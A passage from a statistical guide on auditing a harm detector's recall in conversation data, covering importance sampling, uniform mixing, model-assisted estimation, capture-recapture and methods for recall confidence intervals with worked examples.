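Some measures don't need the weights. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes a human audit of a language model that had judged 48,876 search and recommendation results to be irrelevant, partly relevant or relevant. The audit sampled the rarer verdicts at higher rates. Estimating precision for the "relevant" verdicts required no weights, because those results all came from one group, but estimates that combined groups did require them. Recall always combines flagged and unflagged items, so it needs weights whenever the two are sampled at different rates. When each item has its own chance of selection, even precision needs weights, because flagged conversations no longer all have the same chance. The same sample can still be used to estimate both measures, as *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) points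 out, although the best probabilities for one are not the best for the other.

### The best probabilities for recall

As before, *F* is the number of flagged harms, *M* the number of missed harms and *R* recall. Let *a* be the factor by which an error counts toward recall, 1 − R for a flagged conversation and R for an unflagged one, and let *p* be the conversation's chance of being harmful. The expected variance of estimated recall is then approximately

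variance = [ sum over all items of a² × p × (1/π − 1) ] / (F + M)²

Raising one conversation's π slightly lowers the sum at a rate of a²p / π². As with Neyman allocation, the variance is lowest when that rate is the same everywhere, which happens when

π ∝ R × √p for an unflagged item

π ∝ (1 − R) × √p for a flagged item

*Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010) derives the best selection probabilities for estimating a family of measures that includes precision, recall and F1. *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (Sawade, 2013) gives the version for recall. *ImportanceSampler* in the open-source package oasis implements the method, and setting its alpha parameter to zero selects recall.

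At a recall of 75%, *R* is three times 1 − *R*, so an unflagged conversation should have the same selection probability as a flagged one that is nine times as likely to be harmful. Among unflagged conversations, one that is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another should be only 10 times as likely to be selected. If *p* is the same throughout a band and harm is rare, the result is nearly the same as Neyman allocation.

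The square root is essential because drawing unflagged conversations in proportion to *p* itself, like dividing labels among bands in proportion to missed harm, estimates the total no better than a simple random sample would. Pinterest's formula sets an item's priority to its number of views times (score^γ + ε), where γ is 1 in production and ε is a small constant that keeps every item selectable. If the score were a true probability of harm, the best exponent would be 0.5, and an exponent of 1 would be no better than ignoring the score. Risk scores often aren't probabilities, so Pinterest's choice may still suit its data. Dobi and colleagues report that in simulations the method worked well for γ between about 0.5 and 2 and much worse above 2.

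The formula can also account for labeling time. Sawade shows that the auditor should divide each item's probability by the square root of the time it takes to label, so a conversation that takes four times as long to read should have half the chance of selection. In a simulation that used an email's file size to represent its labeling time, this method matched the accuracy of a random sample with about an eighth of the budget, though it was used to estimate a spam filter's error rate rather than its recall.

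The auditor has to guess both *R* and *p*. A rough value of *R* is enough, as it was for bands. The detector's score can stand in for *p*, preferably after the auditor has checked it against labels from an earlier audit. A wrong guess doesn't bias the harm count, but it can make a single audit badly misleading.

### When the score is confidently wrong

Suppose 300 of the example's 2,000 missed harms have scores close to zero, perhaps because the users wrote in slang the detector doesn't recognize. The auditor's formula gives each of them a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. From the rest of the sample, the auditor correctly estimates that the other conversations contain 1,700 missed harms.

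In 86% of audits, none of the 300 harms enters the sample, so the auditor estimates recall at 6,000 / 7,700, or 78%, when it is really 75%. The auditor can't detect this error from the sample. The standard error is also too small, because it is calculated from the weights of the harms the auditor found.

In most of the other audits, exactly one of the 300 enters the sample. Its weight of 2,000 raises the estimate of missed harm from 1,700 to 3,700 and lowers recall from 78% to 62%. This conversation may look like an outlier, but it is the only evidence of the 300 harms that the score misses. An auditor who routinely discarded such conversations would overestimate recall in every audit.

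The square root reduces the effect of an overconfident score. If the score understates the chance of harm by a factor of 100, the selection probability is too low by a factor of about 10. But a score of zero would exclude the item. Sawade warns of a similar problem when estimating error rates and suggests a lower limit that keeps every item selectable.

### Mixing in a uniform sample

The usual remedy is to reserve a share of the budget for uniform sampling. If that share is ρ, the new probability is

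π = (1 − ρ) × score-based probability + ρ × uniform probability

With 3,000 labels and 990,000 unflagged conversations, the uniform probability is 1/330. With a half share, π is at least 1/660, so no weight can exceed 660, twice the uniform weight. One of the 300 confidently missed harms would have a weight of 567, and drawing it would lower estimated recall to 73% instead of 62%.

| Uniform share | Largest possible weight | Weight of a confidently missed harm | Recall after drawing one of the 300 | Chance of drawing none of the 300 | Relative standard error if the scores are right |
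|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 2,000 | 62% | 86% | 25% |
| 20% | 1,650 | 994 | 69% | 74% | 26% |
| 50% | 660 | 567 | 73% | 59% | 27% |
| 100% | 330 | 330 | 75% | 40% | 41% |

The last column uses the collection described at the start of this section, where half of each band's harm is in its top tenth. A uniform share of 20% barely reduces precision if the scores are right. A 50% share protects better against bad scores but loses most of the advantage over three bands, whose relative standard error is 28%. Even a fully uniform sample would miss all of the 300 in 40% of audits, so mixing limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't ensure that the auditor discovers it.

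In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the share ρ from data. They first fit a model of how large the score's errors are, then pick the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. In a more cautious version, they pick the ρ that does best when the error model is wrong by up to a set amount. If the error model becomes accurate as data accumulate, the resulting estimate is at least as precise in large samples as one from either pure method.

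Their test on US survey data shows why the mixing matters. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from a limited number of responses, using a model's uncertainty to decide whose responses to collect. They had deliberately trained the model on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Sampling by uncertainty alone was less precise than uniform sampling, and the mixture was more precise than either. Approval is common, but when harm is rare, a first audit will contain few or none of the confidently missed harms that a model of the errors would need as examples. Fixing a share of 20% to 50% in advance is more practical.

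Standard diagnostics such as Kish's effective sample size can mislead here. Pinterest's dashboards report this figure, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Unequal weights lower it whether or not they fall on the items that matter. An auditor who used the best probabilities for the three unflagged bands would get an effective sample size of about 2,200 from 3,000 labels, even though the design is as precise as a random sample of about 6,100. Dobi and colleagues also report the number of violations found and the width of the interval, which are more informative when harm is rare.

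### Tests on spam and rare images

Sawade tested the recall formula on a spam filter trained on older emails, using a test collection of 33,296 later emails, all already labeled. On the full collection, the filter had a recall of 97.7% and a precision of 69.3%. Across 1,000 simulated audits, fewer than 150 labels chosen by the formula gave as accurate an estimate of recall as 800 chosen at random. For precision, fewer than 100 were enough.

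These are large savings, but about 5% of the emails in Sawade's wider dataset were spam, roughly 25 times the elusion rate in the example, so a random sample of 800 would contain about 40 spam emails. In further tests on F-measures, the advantage over random sampling persisted when the class of interest was rarer, down to about 1% of news articles. Harms that occur in one in a thousand items or fewer are harder to estimate, because the formula depends more heavily on the accuracy of the low scores.

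Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, studied categories that make up 0.1% of a collection or less. They noted that Sawade's method treats the model's scores as true probabilities, which they often aren't for rare categories. Their method fits a rising curve to the labels collected so far to convert scores into probabilities, uses those probabilities to draw the next batch, and repeats. The first batch has 10 items, and each later batch is twice the size of the one before.

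They tested it on image classifiers for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public image collection, treating each category as a separate yes-or-no task. With about 100 labels, the estimate of F1 had a variance of 0.005, or a typical error of 7 percentage points. A random sample of 100 would usually contain no image from the category. Sampling with uncorrected scores gave slightly less biased estimates but larger errors overall.

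One of their shortcuts is unsuitable for a recall audit. To avoid labeling items that are very unlikely to be positive, the method samples only from the top of the ranking, starting with six times as many items as the model flagged and expanding in each round. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample missed positives and accept a small bias in return for lower variance. In the example collection, the first round would cover the top 60,000 conversations and leave out 880 of the 2,000 missed harms, so its recall estimates would center on 84%. By the eighth round, it would cover the top 270,000 and the estimates would center on 78%. The method suits a developer who wants a quick F1 score, but an auditor measuring missed harm should give the excluded conversations a small chance of selection instead.

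### Combining bands with individual probabilities

An auditor can also fix the number of labels in each band and then give the items within it individual selection probabilities, so that an unlucky draw can't leave a band with too few labels. Two Amazon researchers, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), tested this combination on six datasets in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divided the labels among the bands in proportion to band size, and measured efficiency as the mean squared error of a simple random sample divided by that of the combined method.

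| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Bands only | Individual probabilities only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
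| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | Not listed | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

The combination did worse than individual probabilities alone in the last three rows. On CIFAR10 and Amazon's data the gap was well within the simulation error, so only the gap on Digits suggests a real difference. On MNIST, a method that updated its probabilities as labels arrived did even better, at 10.31 with 100 labels. The bands and the exponent applied to the score varied between datasets, and sometimes between sample sizes. An auditor has to choose them before seeing any labels, and so may get less benefit.

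The paper's two theorems give conditions under which combining bands with individual probabilities should help. The combination does better than bands alone if drawing by score reduces the variance within bands on average, with larger bands counting more, so it can still help when the score is poor in some bands. It does better than individual probabilities alone if the gain from fixing each band's number of labels outweighs any loss from dividing the labels in proportion to band size.

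However, the published inequality for the second comparison is unreliable. It assumes that the average weighted label in a band equals the band's error rate. That is true only if importance sampling alone would give the band the same share of labels as its share of items, and in that case the combination can't be less precise than importance sampling alone. In the example, the highest unflagged band holds 2% of the unflagged conversations, but the best individual probabilities give it 14% of the labels. If harm is evenly spread within each band, the combination with proportional allocation has a relative standard error of 40%, compared with 28% for individual probabilities alone.

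Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose proportional allocation because the auditor doesn't know each band's standard deviation before sampling. For rare harm, even a rough guess at Neyman allocation is better. Within each band, the auditor can then use each item's score to set its chance of selection, and draw a share of the sample uniformly as protection.

All six tests estimated the overall error rate, which counts false alarms and missed harms together, and the paper leaves other measures to later work. In the example, the best selection probabilities for estimating the error rate would give 17% of the labels to flagged conversations, where false alarms are common, while the best ones for recall would give them 8%. Among unflagged conversations, though, missed harms are the only possible errors, so the error rate is the same as elusion. The method should therefore also work for that part of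 a recall audit. The test on Amazon's data, with an error rate of 0.44%, comes closest to the example's elusion of 0.2%.

### Using a second model to guide the sample

A second detector can help to find harms that the first one scored near zero. The auditor raises the selection probability of the conversations that the second detector flags, but doesn't treat the flags as labels. The second model described earlier flagged 20,000 conversations in the lowest band, 240 of them harmful. With 3,000 labels, the best probabilities would raise the chance of selecting each of those 240 from 1 in 520 to about 1 in 77. Conversations that neither model flags would still have a chance of about 1 in 830.

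This use of a second model is safe because people still decide what is harmful, so a useless model only wastes labels.

Letting the second model replace the human labels is riskier. For example, a language model might read all 990,000 unflagged conversations and mark 3,000 as harmful, correctly finding 1,200 of the 2,000 missed harms and raising 1,800 false alarms. It would classify 99.7% of the conversations correctly, yet counting the conversations it marks would overstate missed harm by half. False alarms are the main problem when harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items violate a policy, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the model's positive classifications wrong.

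### Correcting model labels with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference uses the model's verdicts on every item and a human sample to correct them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the general formula. For a simple random sample of unflagged conversations, it becomes

estimated missed harm = λ × (model's count) + (weight) × sum over the sample of (human label − λ × model label)

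Labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and λ sets how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it corrects the model's total of 3,000. A sample of 3,000 conversations would contain, on average, 2.4 harms that the model missed and 5.5 of its false alarms. Each sampled conversation represents 330, so the correction is 330 × (2.4 − 5.5), or about −1,000, which gives the right total of 2,000. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

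Unbiased doesn't mean precise. With λ at one, the sampling error comes from the model's 2,600 mistakes, whereas without the model it comes from the 2,000 harms. Using the model therefore makes the estimate worse. The best λ is approximately the model's precision on these conversations, here 40%, and the variance then falls by a simple proportion:

reduction in variance ≈ model's recall × model's precision

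In the example, the variance falls by 60% × 40%, or 24%, which is equivalent to adding about a third more labels. To halve the variance, a model would need a recall and a precision of about 71% each on conversations that the first detector has already passed as benign.

| Use of the second model, with 3,000 human labels | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Not used | 41% |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 46% |
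| Best correction (λ = 0.4) | 35% |
| Sampling its 3,000 positive verdicts at a higher rate | 27% |

In the last row, the model's positive and negative verdicts form two bands, and Neyman allocation divides the labels between them. This design gains more than the best correction because it changes which conversations people read. Once the bands account for the verdicts, correcting for them again adds nothing.

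Active inference, the method that Li and colleagues build on, combines both ideas. It starts with the model's predictions for all items, samples uncertain items more often, and adds each sampled item's error divided by its selection probability π. The best π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, which is √(p(1 − p)) if the prediction is a well-calibrated probability *p*. For rare harm, this is almost the same as the √p derived above, so the predictions add little beyond guiding the sample.

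Studies of common outcomes can give too favorable an impression. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the share of news headlines that contain misinformation, using three language models and an adaptive human sample. It needed 616 human labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be useless for an elusion of 0.2%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of labels a study needs, which reduce to the ordinary formulas when the predictions are uninformative. An auditor who hasn't yet tested the second model on missed harms should therefore plan for the ordinary number of labels.

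A different correction uses the model's error rates. If *q* is the share of items the model marks as harmful, *s* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, then

true rate of harm = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the 990,000 conversations, *q* is 0.303%, *s* is 60% and *f* is 0.182%, which gives an estimate of 0.2%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that a judge can be highly accurate overall and still have too small a gap between *s* and *f* for the correction to work. Here the gap is wide, but the numerator, *q* − *f*, is a small difference between two small rates. If the auditor estimated *f* from 3,000 benign conversations, they would find only five or six false alarms. The estimated number of missed harms would then have an error of about 64%, even if the auditor knew the model's recall, *s*, exactly. Measuring recall would also require a representative set of missed harms,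 which the auditor doesn't have.

Pinterest applies this correction only when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels is large enough to be mistaken for a real change. In the example, the false positive rate is 60% of the measured prevalence.

### Estimating missed harm from the overlap of two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many in a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, seems to offer a way to estimate missed harm without sampling the benign pile. Run two detectors on the collection, have people confirm the harms each one flagged, and count how many both found:

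estimated total harms = (harms found by the first × harms found by the second) / harms found by both

The estimated recall of the first detector is the share of the second detector's harms that the first also found. In the example, the first detector found 6,000 of the 8,000 harms. Suppose the second found 4,000 and the two work independently, so the first is equally likely to find a harm whether or not the second found it. They would then have about 3,000 harms in common. The estimated total is 6,000 × 4,000 / 3,000 = 8,000, and the estimated recall is 3,000 / 4,000 = 75%. Both are correct.

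Different detectors' flags are rarely independent, because some harms are easier to find than others. In the earlier mix of 6,000 obvious and 2,000 subtle harms, the first detector flags 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Suppose the second flags 60% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, and that its flags are independent of the first detector's within each kind.

| Kind of harm | Total | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both |
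|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 6,000 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 3,240 |
| Subtle | 2,000 | 600 | 400 | 120 |
| All | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 3,360 |

The estimated total is now 7,143 and the estimated recall is 84%. The method estimates only 1,143 missed harms when there are 2,000. Both detectors detect obvious harms more easily, so the harms the second one finds are unusually easy for the first to find. In general, if two detectors tend to miss the same harms, their finds overlap too much, which makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

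The bias can also go the other way. If one detector specializes in threats and the other in self-harm, they will find few of the same harms. An overlap of 2,400 in the example would give an estimated total of 10,000 and a recall of 60%. But two language models that apply the same written policy are more likely to miss the same harms than to specialize in different ones. We can't tell from the overlap which case applies, because we don't know how many harms both detectors missed.

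A random human sample of the whole collection avoids the problem. The auditor can guarantee that this second catch is independent of the detector, because chance alone decides which harms enter it. The share of those harms that the detector flagged is the direct estimate of recall used in e-discovery.

Two detectors can still set an upper limit on the first one's recall without assuming the detectors are independent. In the table, the second detector found 640 harms that the first had missed. Once people have confirmed them, the first detector's recall can be at most 6,000 / 6,640, or about 90%. The other 1,360 missed harms are in conversations that neither detector flagged, and estimating their number still requires a random sample of those conversations.

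## How is a confidence interval for recall computed?

The best-tested way to compute a confidence interval for recall is by simulation. A program draws a plausible number of harmful items for each score band, calculates recall from those numbers, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Simpler formulas work when the samples contain many harmful items, but their intervals are often too narrow when people have found only a few missed harms.

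Suppose an audit of the example collection uses the Neyman allocation worked out earlier for the unflagged bands, adds 500 flagged conversations, and gets these results:

| Group | Items | Labels | Harmful | Estimated harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 300 | 6,000 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 20,000 | 421 | 21 | 998 |
| Unflagged, middle scores | 170,000 | 1,035 | 4 | 657 |
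| Unflagged, lowest scores | 800,000 | 1,544 | 0 | 0 |

Estimated recall is 6,000 / 7,655, or 78%, but the true recall is 75%. The labelers found no harm in the lowest band, which happens in 54% of such audits, so the estimate leaves out the 320 harms the detector missed there.

### Why estimates of recall are skewed and biased

Recall is a ratio of two estimates, and the number of missed harms is in its denominator. An underestimate of that number raises estimated recall more than an equal overestimate lowers it. Webber illustrates this with a search that retrieved 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and left 100,000 unretrieved, 3,000 of them relevant, so true recall is 25%. The auditor labels 100 documents from each part, so the unretrieved sample contains three relevant documents on average.

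The table shows what the auditor would estimate if the retrieved sample happened to give exactly the right answer.

| Relevant documents in the unretrieved sample | Estimated recall | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 17% | 10% |
| 6 or more | 14% or less | 8% |

Finding two documents too few doubles the estimate to 50%, while finding two too many lowers it only to 17%. The average estimate is therefore 31%, six points above the true recall of 25%. The estimate can also take only certain values, with none between 50% and 100%, so a bell curve describes its distribution poorly.

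The bias shrinks quickly as more missed harm turns up in the sample. In the example audit it is about 0.4 percentage points, compared with a typical error of more than 5 points. The skew is still a problem, because an interval symmetric around the estimate will be wrong at both ends.

### The naive binomial interval

The simplest method treats recall as an ordinary proportion of the harms in the sample. The audit found 325 harmful conversations, so the interval would be

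78% ± 1.96 × √( 0.78 × 0.22 / 325 )

or 74% to 83%. This would be reasonable if every harmful conversation had the same chance of selection. But 300 of the 325 harms come from the flagged sample. They show how many harms the detector caught, and the uncertainty in recall comes almost entirely from how many it missed. Labeling another 500 flagged conversations would make this interval much narrower without revealing anything about missed harm.

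### The normal approximation

A better method calculates the error in each part of the sample and works out how much each error moves recall. Statisticians call this propagation of error. With *F* for flagged harms and *M* for missed harms, it has four steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the harm count in each band, using the formula for stratified sampling.
2. Add up the variances of the unflagged bands to get Var(M). The flagged sample gives Var(F).
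3. Combine them: Var(recall) = ( M² × Var(F) + F² × Var(M) ) / (F + M)⁴
4. Take the square root, multiply by 1.96, and add and subtract the result from estimated recall.

In the example, the standard error is about 214 for flagged harms and 389 for missed harms. Step 3 gives recall a standard error of 4.0 points, so the interval is 78% plus or minus 8 points, or 70% to 86%.

*F* is in both the numerator and the denominator of recall, so part of its error cancels out. The formula in step 3 accounts for this, but the official intervals did not in one year's legal search evaluation at TREC, a series of tests of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When Webber recalculated them, the interval for one set of results shrank from 11%–58% to 14%–55%.

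The normal method's more serious fault is in step 1, which estimates a band's variance from the harm rate in its sample. In the lowest band that rate is zero, so the estimated variance is zero too, as though the auditor knew that none of the band's 800,000 conversations was harmful. By the rule of three, the band could hold about 1,550 missed harms. Adding those to the other 1,655 would put recall at 6,000 / 9,209, or 65%, well below the interval's lower end. If none of the unflagged samples contained any harm, the method would estimate recall at 100% with a margin of error of zero.

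Finding one harmful conversation in the lowest band would widen the normal interval, which would then run from 62% to 85%. The interval is therefore narrowest when the sample contains the least information about missed harm.

This fault affects all sorts of small-sample evaluations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true success rates ranged from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was small because few simulated success rates were close to zero. In the example's lowest band, the normal interval has no width in 54% of samples, so it can contain the true rate at most 46% of the time.

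### Adding imaginary labels

The auditor can also fix the normal interval by adding made-up labels to each band, like those added after a pilot. The Laplace adjustment adds one harmful and one benign label, and the Agresti-Coull adjustment adds two of each. The auditor then applies the normal method to the adjusted counts.

Both adjustments work well for a single proportion that isn't too close to zero. In the example, one imaginary harm in the lowest band stands for 517 missed harms, more than the band contains. The Laplace interval is 60% to 83%, centered on 72%, and the Agresti-Coull interval is 54% to 78%, centered on 66%. Webber also found in simulations that when harm is rare, adding two labels of each kind overestimates missed harm so much that the interval can be less reliable than with no adjustment.

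### Koopman's interval for a ratio

Recall depends only on the ratio of missed harms to flagged harms:

recall = 1 / (1 + M / F)

An interval for M / F therefore gives an interval for recall, with the ends swapped because a high ratio means low recall. In 1984 Koopman published a method for computing an interval for the ratio of two proportions. The method tests whether the two samples are compatible with each possible value of the ratio, and the interval consists of the values that pass. Because the test uses the error expected at each candidate value, it still works when one of the samples contains few harms.

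If the auditor had instead drawn a simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged conversations and found 6 harmful ones, the estimated recall would be 75%. Koopman's interval would be about 58% to 87%, extending 17 points below the estimate and 12 above.

The method needs a simple random sample from each of the two parts, so it is hard to use with score bands. It also doesn't account for how much of the collection the auditor has labeled, so the interval is too wide when the samples cover a large share of the items.

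### The beta-binomial method

Webber recommends a Bayesian method. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each harm rate is before any labeling, and updates that prior with the labels to get a posterior distribution. The prior is a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5. It has about the same influence as one extra label split equally between harmful and benign, so the data soon outweigh it.

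Adapted to score bands, the method works as follows:

1. For every band, flagged or unflagged, write down its size *N*, the number of labels *n* and the number of harmful items found *x*.
2. Draw a harm rate *q* at random from the distribution Beta(0.5 + x, 0.5 + n − x).
3. Draw the number of harmful items among the band's N − n unlabeled ones from a binomial distribution with rate *q*, and add the *x* already found.
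4. Add up the simulated harms in the flagged bands to get *F*, and those in the unflagged bands to get *M*.
5. Calculate F / (F + M) and store the result.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 40,000 times and sort the results. The 1,000th and 39,000th values are the ends of the 95% interval.
7. If no unflagged sample contained any harm, set the upper end to 100%. If no flagged sample did, set the lower end to 0%.

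Webber's version took about 50 milliseconds on a single processor in 2012, so the computation costs almost nothing compared with the labeling.

For the example audit, the interval is about 64% to 83%, with a median simulated recall of 76%. The lowest band accounts for most of the difference from the normal interval. Its simulated number of missed harms has a median of 120 but a mean of about 260, and exceeds 1,300 in 2.5% of simulations. If the labelers had found one harmful conversation in that band, this interval would have widened only to about 58% to 81%, while the normal interval would have widened dramatically.

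A simpler version, which Webber calls the beta method, skips step 3 and multiplies *q* by the number of unlabeled items. Its intervals are almost the same when the auditor labels 1,544 of 800,000 conversations, but they are too narrow when the sample is a large part of the collection.

The prior matters when reviewers find no harm in a band's sample. Setting both of the prior's parameters to 1 makes every harm rate equally likely in advance, and the example's interval would then be about 60% to 81%. But this prior gives a harm rate above 50% the same probability as one below 50%, which is unrealistic for conversations that a detector has already passed as benign.

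The table sets out the results for the example audit.

| Method | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 74% to 83% |
| Normal | 70% to 86% |
| Normal with one imaginary label of each kind | 60% to 83% |
| Normal with two imaginary labels of each kind | 54% to 78% |
| Beta-binomial, prior of 1 | 60% to 81% |
| Beta-binomial, prior of 0.5 | 64% to 83% |

All six intervals contain the true recall of 75%, so this one audit can't show which method is best. Comparing the methods requires repeating the audit many times on collections where the true recall is known.

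### How often the intervals are right

Webber ran that test on three kinds of simulated document collections. In the neutral scenario, between 2% and 80% of the documents were relevant. The legal scenario imitated e-discovery, with 500,000 to 50 million documents, of which 0.3% to 11.5% were relevant. In the small scenario, collections had 1,000 to 10,000 documents, and the auditor labeled up to half of the retrieved documents.

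For each scenario, Webber generated 1,000 collections with different sizes, prevalences and recalls, then drew 1,000 samples from each and computed every interval. The table gives their coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true recall, which should be 95%.

| Method | Neutral | Legal | Small | Average width, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 90% | 70% | 93% | 13 points |
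| Normal | 94% | 86% | 93% | 23 points |
| Normal, one imaginary label of each kind | 95% | 90% | 95% | 27 points |
| Normal, two imaginary labels of each kind | 95% | 83% | 93% | 24 points |
| Koopman | 95% | 95% | 97% | 27 points |
| Beta, prior of 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 92% | 28 points |
| Beta-binomial, prior of 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 26 points |
| Beta-binomial, prior of 0.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 28 points |

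The legal scenario is closest to a harm audit, although relevant documents were about four times as common, on average, as harm is in the example. The naive interval missed the true recall in 30% of samples and the normal interval in 14%. The beta-binomial method with a prior of 0.5 had the right coverage in all three scenarios, and its intervals were about equally likely to be too high or too low. A prior of 1 tended to understate recall, while a prior that Webber calculated separately for each sample and population size tended to overstate it.

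The averages don't show how much the normal method's coverage varied between collections. On most collections, its coverage was only slightly worse than the beta-binomial method's, and on a substantial minority it was closer to 95%. On a few, it fell far below 95%. An auditor can't tell from the sample which kind of collection they have, so the beta-binomial method is the better choice because it never fails badly.

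The simulations divided each collection only into retrieved and unretrieved documents, so they don't test the version with score bands, even though Webber recommends it. An auditor can check that version before labeling by inventing a collection with plausible harm rates, drawing a few thousand simulated audits from it, and counting how often the interval contains the known recall.

Webber applied the banded version to real results from TREC's 2009 legal evaluation, where the true recalls were unknown. One team had an estimated recall of 78%. The normal interval ran from 49% to 107%, even though recall cannot exceed 100% and the team was known to have missed several relevant documents. The beta-binomial interval ran from 45% to 93%.

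The normal interval failed less obviously for another team. The team's estimated recall was 87%, and the normal interval of 83% to 90% looks plausible and precise, but the beta-binomial interval was 62% to 88%. The sample from the documents that no team had retrieved contained few or no relevant ones, and the normal interval was calculated as if this were strong evidence that hardly any existed.

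### Bands where the auditor finds no harm

Doctors and engineers had to interpret samples with no observed events long before anyone audited detectors. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces medical warnings about such samples to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which stressed that seeing no complications doesn't show that a treatment has no risk. Later authors in emergency medicine recommended exact intervals or the rule of three over the normal approximation.

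*SignalCount* (2026) describes a service with a similar safeguard. The service estimates how many records match a description by checking a sample. If the sample contains no match, it reports an upper limit instead of an interval from zero to zero. This limit is the match rate at which a sample of n records would still have a 10% chance of containing no match, which is 2.3 / n rather than 3 / n. In the example's lowest band, that limit would mean up to about 1,190 missed harms.

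But *SignalCount*'s upper limit is never below 1%. A limit of 1% would allow 8,000 missed harms in a band of 800,000 and put the lower end of the interval for recall at 38%. This may be acceptable for deciding whether a group of patients is large enough to study, but it's far too coarse for a recall audit.

Adding the upper limits of several bands is also too pessimistic when no harm was found in any of them, because the bands are very unlikely to all be at their upper limits at once. If the auditor had divided the lowest band into four equal bands and labeled 386 conversations in each without finding harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1,550 missed harms per band, or 6,200 in total. With the same labels treated as a sample from one band, the upper limit would be only about 1,550 altogether.

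The beta-binomial method has a milder form of this problem, because every band gets its own prior. With four bands, the simulated number of missed harms in those 800,000 conversations would average about 1,030 instead of 260, and the median simulated recall would fall from 76% to 69%. The extra simulated harms come entirely from the priors, which is another reason to use few bands. Auditors who use many can agree in advance to merge neighboring low-score bands when computing the interval, if they sample those bands at the same rate.

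### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. A program draws a new sample, with replacement, from the labels the auditor already has, recalculates recall, and repeats this thousands of times. If the original sample was divided into score bands, the program redraws within each band and weights the labels as before.

All 1,544 labels in the lowest band are benign, so every sample the bootstrap redraws from them contains only benign labels. The bootstrap interval for the example is therefore close to the normal one, and it also leaves out any missed harm in the lowest band that the original sample didn't contain. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a bootstrap for samples with different selection rates, but limits it to designs with a small number of large bands.

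The bootstrap can do badly even on simple proportions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on small samples of yes-or-no data, using intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it 82.5% of the time on average and 16.6% in the worst case. The Wilson interval, which calculates the error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, averaged 95.3%, with a minimum of 90.8%. Intervals from a beta distribution with a prior of 0.5 averaged 95.6%, with a minimum of 89%.

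The bootstrap is also unreliable for ratios. Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage for F1 was consistently too low, while a Bayesian simulation similar to the beta-binomial method came close to the intended level. They used a single random sample rather than separate samples of flagged and unflagged items, so their exact procedure doesn't apply to most recall audits.

### Exact intervals

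The beta-binomial interval is approximate. It is designed to contain the true recall 95% of the time on average over many kinds of collection, so its coverage can be lower for a particular one. An exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true value is, and its coverage is usually higher. For samples of 20 items, Webber puts the average coverage of the standard exact interval for a proportion at 97.7%.

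In the example's lowest band, where all 1,544 labels were benign, the beta-binomial method gives a 95% upper limit of about 990 missed harms, while the rule of three gives 1,550. If the band held 1,100 harms, 12% of samples would contain none of them, and the beta-binomial limit would be too low for all of those samples. The method is approximate, so it doesn't guarantee that its limit is too low at most 5% of the time. It offsets the extra errors in this case with limits that are high enough more than 95% of the time in other cases.

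Good exact methods exist for a single band. The number of harms in a random sample drawn without replacement from a finite band follows the hypergeometric distribution. Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021), in *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, calculate exact intervals with the smallest possible average size and provide software for them.

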